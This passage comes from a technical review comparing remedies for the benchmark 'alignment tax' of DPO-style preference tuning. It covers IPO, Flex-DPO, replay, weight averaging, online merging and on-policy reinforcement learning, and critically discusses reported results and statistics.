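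$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

With β at 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5. If the margin grows beyond that, the loss rises again and training reduces the margin. IPO doesn't prevent the chosen response from becoming less likely than it was under the reference model, because log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one meet the target exactly.

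When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-7B with IPO, the benchmark average was 58.1, compared with 58.4 for DPO and 57.3 before either. IPO's gain on MT-Bench was less than half of DPO's. Because DPO had not lowered the benchmark average, the result provides little evidence about whether unbounded margins lower MMLU.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, instead weakened the push on the rejected response. They argue that DPO pushes ever harder on the rejected response as it becomes unlikely, until training does little else. Their Flex-DPO gives the two responses separate values of β:

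$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta_w\,\rho(y_w)-\beta_l\,\rho(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Setting β_l to zero leaves only the push towards the chosen response, which makes the method a form of SFT. Yan and colleagues kept β_w at 0.1 and lowered β_l while training a model to write poems in strict forms. Lowering β_l improved results consistently only down to about 0.08. Flex-DPO also scored higher than DPO and IPO on mathematics. These tests measure the skills that the preference data taught, so they show that the remedy can preserve the intended gain, but not whether it protects unrelated knowledge.

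### Comparing twenty variants

Papers that propose a new loss usually test it on their own choice of model and data. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with DPO and 19 variants in the same software, with five runs each. The pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K training problems, so GSM8K accuracy measures the intended gain. The table shows percentage scores for the variants most relevant here. The model scored 31.2% before this training.

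| Variant | Change to DPO | GSM8K | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Combines SFT with a preference term, no reference model | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | Penalises a fall in the chosen response | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | Sets a target margin | 52.4 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | – | 49.8 | – | – |
| SimPO | Averages over length, no reference model | 38.2 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

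With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if all the variants were equally good. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19, which gives 0.0026. By that standard, SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, and no other variant differed significantly from it.

Li concludes that developers can safely use ordinary DPO, but the experiment was too small to show that the variants are equivalent. Li puts the smallest detectable difference at about one point, but it is closer to seven with five runs per method and a standard deviation of about two points between runs. A real gain of four points, the size observed for ORPO and DPO-Positive, would usually not be statistically significant. In a smaller comparison, run after Li fixed a fault that had stopped the random seeds from working, IPO averaged 52.2% over three runs and DPO 49.1%.

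The study provides no evidence that any variant reduces the alignment tax, because the tax was close to zero. On three general benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande), the model averaged 59.3% before training. DPO and IPO stayed within 0.1 points of that, and SimPO lost 0.3. Li used preference pairs about mathematics, not style, and didn't run MMLU.

The ranking on GSM8K also changed with model size. SimPO was the worst of the offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for SFT. Much of its lead over SFT came from the answer format. Li's main scorer accepts an answer only in the expected form, and with a more tolerant scorer that lead shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.6.

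Saeidi and colleagues compared DPO and its variants after SFT, without SFT, and starting from an instruction-tuned model. The methods helped with mathematics but did little for complex reasoning, and starting from an instruction-tuned model improved truthfulness. Results can therefore depend on the starting model as well as the loss function, and a variant that prevents a drop in benchmark scores for one model may not do so for another.

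### Replaying general data

Replay gives DPO a term for text outside its pairs. The developer mixes general text into training and rewards the model for predicting it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{general text}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

OpenAI's PPO-ptx also replayed pretraining data during RLHF, and it recovered much of the benchmark performance InstructGPT had lost, with little effect on how much people liked its answers. Replay worked less well for Lin and colleagues, who tested it on OpenLLaMA-3B, a model whose pretraining data are public. They replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as they used for RLHF, yet averaging the weights from before and after training gave a better trade-off on two of three benchmarks. They suggest that replay did worse because the sample covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

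The two results are compatible, because OpenAI used a different algorithm and did not compare replay with averaging. Replay has a further problem for most open models. Their original pretraining data are not public, so the developer has to choose substitutes.

Replay can also raise MMLU scores without restoring knowledge. Questions and answers in the replayed data may teach the model the test format, as instruction data probably did in the pretraining of Index SLM. A fair trial would also train the reference model on the replayed data without preference pairs. If its score rises just as much, replay has improved test-taking, and the alignment tax may remain.

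### Averaging weights

Weight averaging needs no extra training. If θ₀ are the weights before preference tuning and θ those after it, the averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

Here α is the fraction of the weight change that is kept, so 0 gives the original model and 1 the tuned one. Losing some of the preference gain seems unavoidable, but a simple calculation suggests why the trade-off can be favourable. If the weight change is small, halving it roughly halves the change in every log-probability, and therefore the reward margin. The KL divergence from the original model depends on the square of the weight change, so it falls to about a quarter. If damage is proportional to KL divergence, halving the weight change removes about three quarters of the damage but only about half of the reward margin.

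Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA, and distillation, which penalises changes in the model's outputs. All of them reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly every alternative, including at equal reward, so it did more than undo part of the training. Averaging only the first third of the layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues suggest that early layers hold features useful for both kinds of task, and that combining two versions of those layers makes the features more reliable.

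They then let α differ between three groups of layers while keeping its average fixed. For Zephyr 7B, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, a difference of about ten of the test's 805 prompts. This is better evidence that averaging did little harm to the answers than that it improved them.

Lin and colleagues recommend an average α of 0.2. In the formula as printed, this keeps only a fifth of the change from preference tuning. It would be surprising if so little preserved the whole preference gain, so a developer who wants to copy the setting should check which model gets the weight of 0.2. They didn't run MMLU, so their work doesn't show that averaging restores points lost there.

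Lu and colleagues did run MMLU. They trained each model with DPO on UltraFeedback and compared averaging with *online merging*, which combines weights at every training step:

$$\theta^{(t)}=\theta^{(t-1)}+(1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta\theta)+\alpha\,F(\theta_{\text{SFT}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here Δθ is the update that Adam would have made, and θ_SFT − θ_base is the change that SFT made to the pretrained model. In this version, called OnDARE, the function F randomly keeps a small share of the entries and sets the rest to zero. OnTIES instead keeps the largest entries and resolves sign conflicts.

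| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | Before DPO | 59.1 | 6.97 | 10.7 |
| | DPO | 59.4 | 7.18 | 11.7 |
| | DPO, β adjusted | 59.5 | 6.95 | 11.7 |
| | DPO, then averaging | 59.2 | 6.90 | 10.0 |
| | OnDARE | 59.7 | 7.30 | 11.9 |
| | OnTIES | 60.4 | 7.10 | 12.6 |
| LLaMA 3 8B Instruct | Before DPO | 65.7 | 7.97 | 22.9 |
| | DPO | 65.7 | 8.04 | 24.1 |
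| | DPO, β adjusted | 65.8 | 8.12 | 23.1 |
| | DPO, then averaging | 65.2 | 8.15 | 24.1 |
| | OnDARE | 65.5 | 8.23 | 25.7 |
| | OnTIES | 65.6 | 8.20 | 24.9 |

DPO didn't lower MMLU for either model, so there was no loss for the remedies to repair. Averaging erased Qwen's gains on both preference tests but didn't reduce LLaMA's. OnDARE kept or increased both models' preference gains, although many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

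DPO did lower the smaller Qwen1.5-1.8B's score on agent tasks, from 70.8 to 67.5. Averaging brought it back up to 70.5 but left the model's AlpacaEval score lower than before DPO. OnDARE kept the AlpacaEval gain from DPO but lowered the agent score further, to 65.8.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from merging. Lu and colleagues got their best balance with α near 5 × 10⁻⁷. By their formula, 1,000 steps at that setting would add at most 0.05% of the SFT change. Setting α to zero leaves only the random dropping of updates, an older method called ChildTuning. For LLaMA, ChildTuning alone gave two thirds of OnDARE's improvement over DPO on AlpacaEval.

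*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a reason to choose α by testing the model's outputs rather than measuring how far its weights have moved. In a small network, the total change in the weights explained 34% of the variation in forgetting, while KL divergence from the original model explained 96%. Two averaged models could therefore be equally far from their originals in weight space and have forgotten very different amounts.

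Recovery through averaging doesn't show whether DPO removed knowledge from the model. Averaging partly restores the original weights, so the score could recover even if the tuned model had lost the facts.

### On-policy reinforcement learning

Shenfeld and colleagues ran the most careful test of a remedy that keeps the intended gain. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model wrote new responses at every stage and received a reward for correct ones, with no KL penalty. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared them at equal performance on the new task, so that a method couldn't look safer just by learning less.

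Reinforcement learning on a new task left performance on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, nearly unchanged. SFT matched it on the new task only by losing older abilities, and the loss was sharpest after training on mathematics. KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task's prompts, predicted the amount of forgetting. The fit explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

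Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation directly on the small network. They trained it to recognise digits and items of clothing, then to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit was an acceptable answer for an image of an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally correct. When they ran SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions, it caused less forgetting about clothing than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore came from staying close to the original model, and SFT can have the same advantage if the data is suitable.

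They also separated the effect of on-policy data from that of rejected responses, using the chemistry task:

| Method | Model's own responses | Pushes down wrong responses | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | Yes | Yes | Little |
| SFT on the model's own correct responses, renewed during training | Yes | No | Little |
| SFT on given responses | No | No | More |
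| SimPO on given pairs | No | Yes | More |

In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, the source of the responses had a large effect on forgetting, while training against wrong responses had little. This is evidence against rejected responses as the main cause of forgetting. The results also suggest that offline preference tuning is prone to forgetting, because SimPO behaved like SFT. But they did not test DPO, which uses a reference model, while SimPO does not.

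A middle course is to run DPO on a fixed set of pairs that the model wrote before training. Yan and colleagues tried this with mathematics problems, using GPT-4 to pick the best and worst of eight responses. The table gives the share of test answers that GPT-4 awarded full marks:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Baichuan2 13B | Baichuan2 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 32.2 | 44.5 |
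| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| From elsewhere | Model's own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Model's own | From elsewhere | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| From elsewhere | From elsewhere | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Pairs written entirely by the model being trained (on-policy pairs) worked best at both model sizes, although for the larger model their advantage over pairs from other sources was less than a point. The rejected responses from other sources came from a weaker model, so the pairs differed in quality as well as source. The test also measured the skill being trained, so it shows that on-policy pairs need not reduce the intended gain, but it does not show that they protect MMLU scores.

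The losses in Gemma and the byte-level Qwen model show that such pairs are no guarantee. One reason may be that a fixed set of pairs grows out of date as the model changes, whereas reinforcement learning keeps collecting new ones. Another is that some style changes require a large shift however the developer trains. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the closest distribution containing only acceptable responses is the original one with the unacceptable responses removed. If a share P of the original responses was acceptable, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is

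$$D_{\text{KL}}=\log\frac{1}{P}$$

A model that already writes in the wanted style half the time needs a divergence of only 0.7, while one that does so once in a thousand responses needs at least 6.9. On-policy training can avoid unnecessary change but can't go below this minimum, so a developer who wants a style the model rarely uses should expect a greater risk to other abilities.

It remains uncertain whether offline DPO forgets as much as SFT. In Geng and colleagues' experiment on weak responses, SFT lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by several points, while DPO with the same chosen responses didn't lower it. That seems to conflict with the SimPO result. But Geng and colleagues didn't compare models that had learned the same amount, and DPO may have changed the model less. To settle this, a developer could train DPO and SFT models at many settings, match them on the desired style, and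 compare their MMLU scores and their KL divergence on the training prompts.
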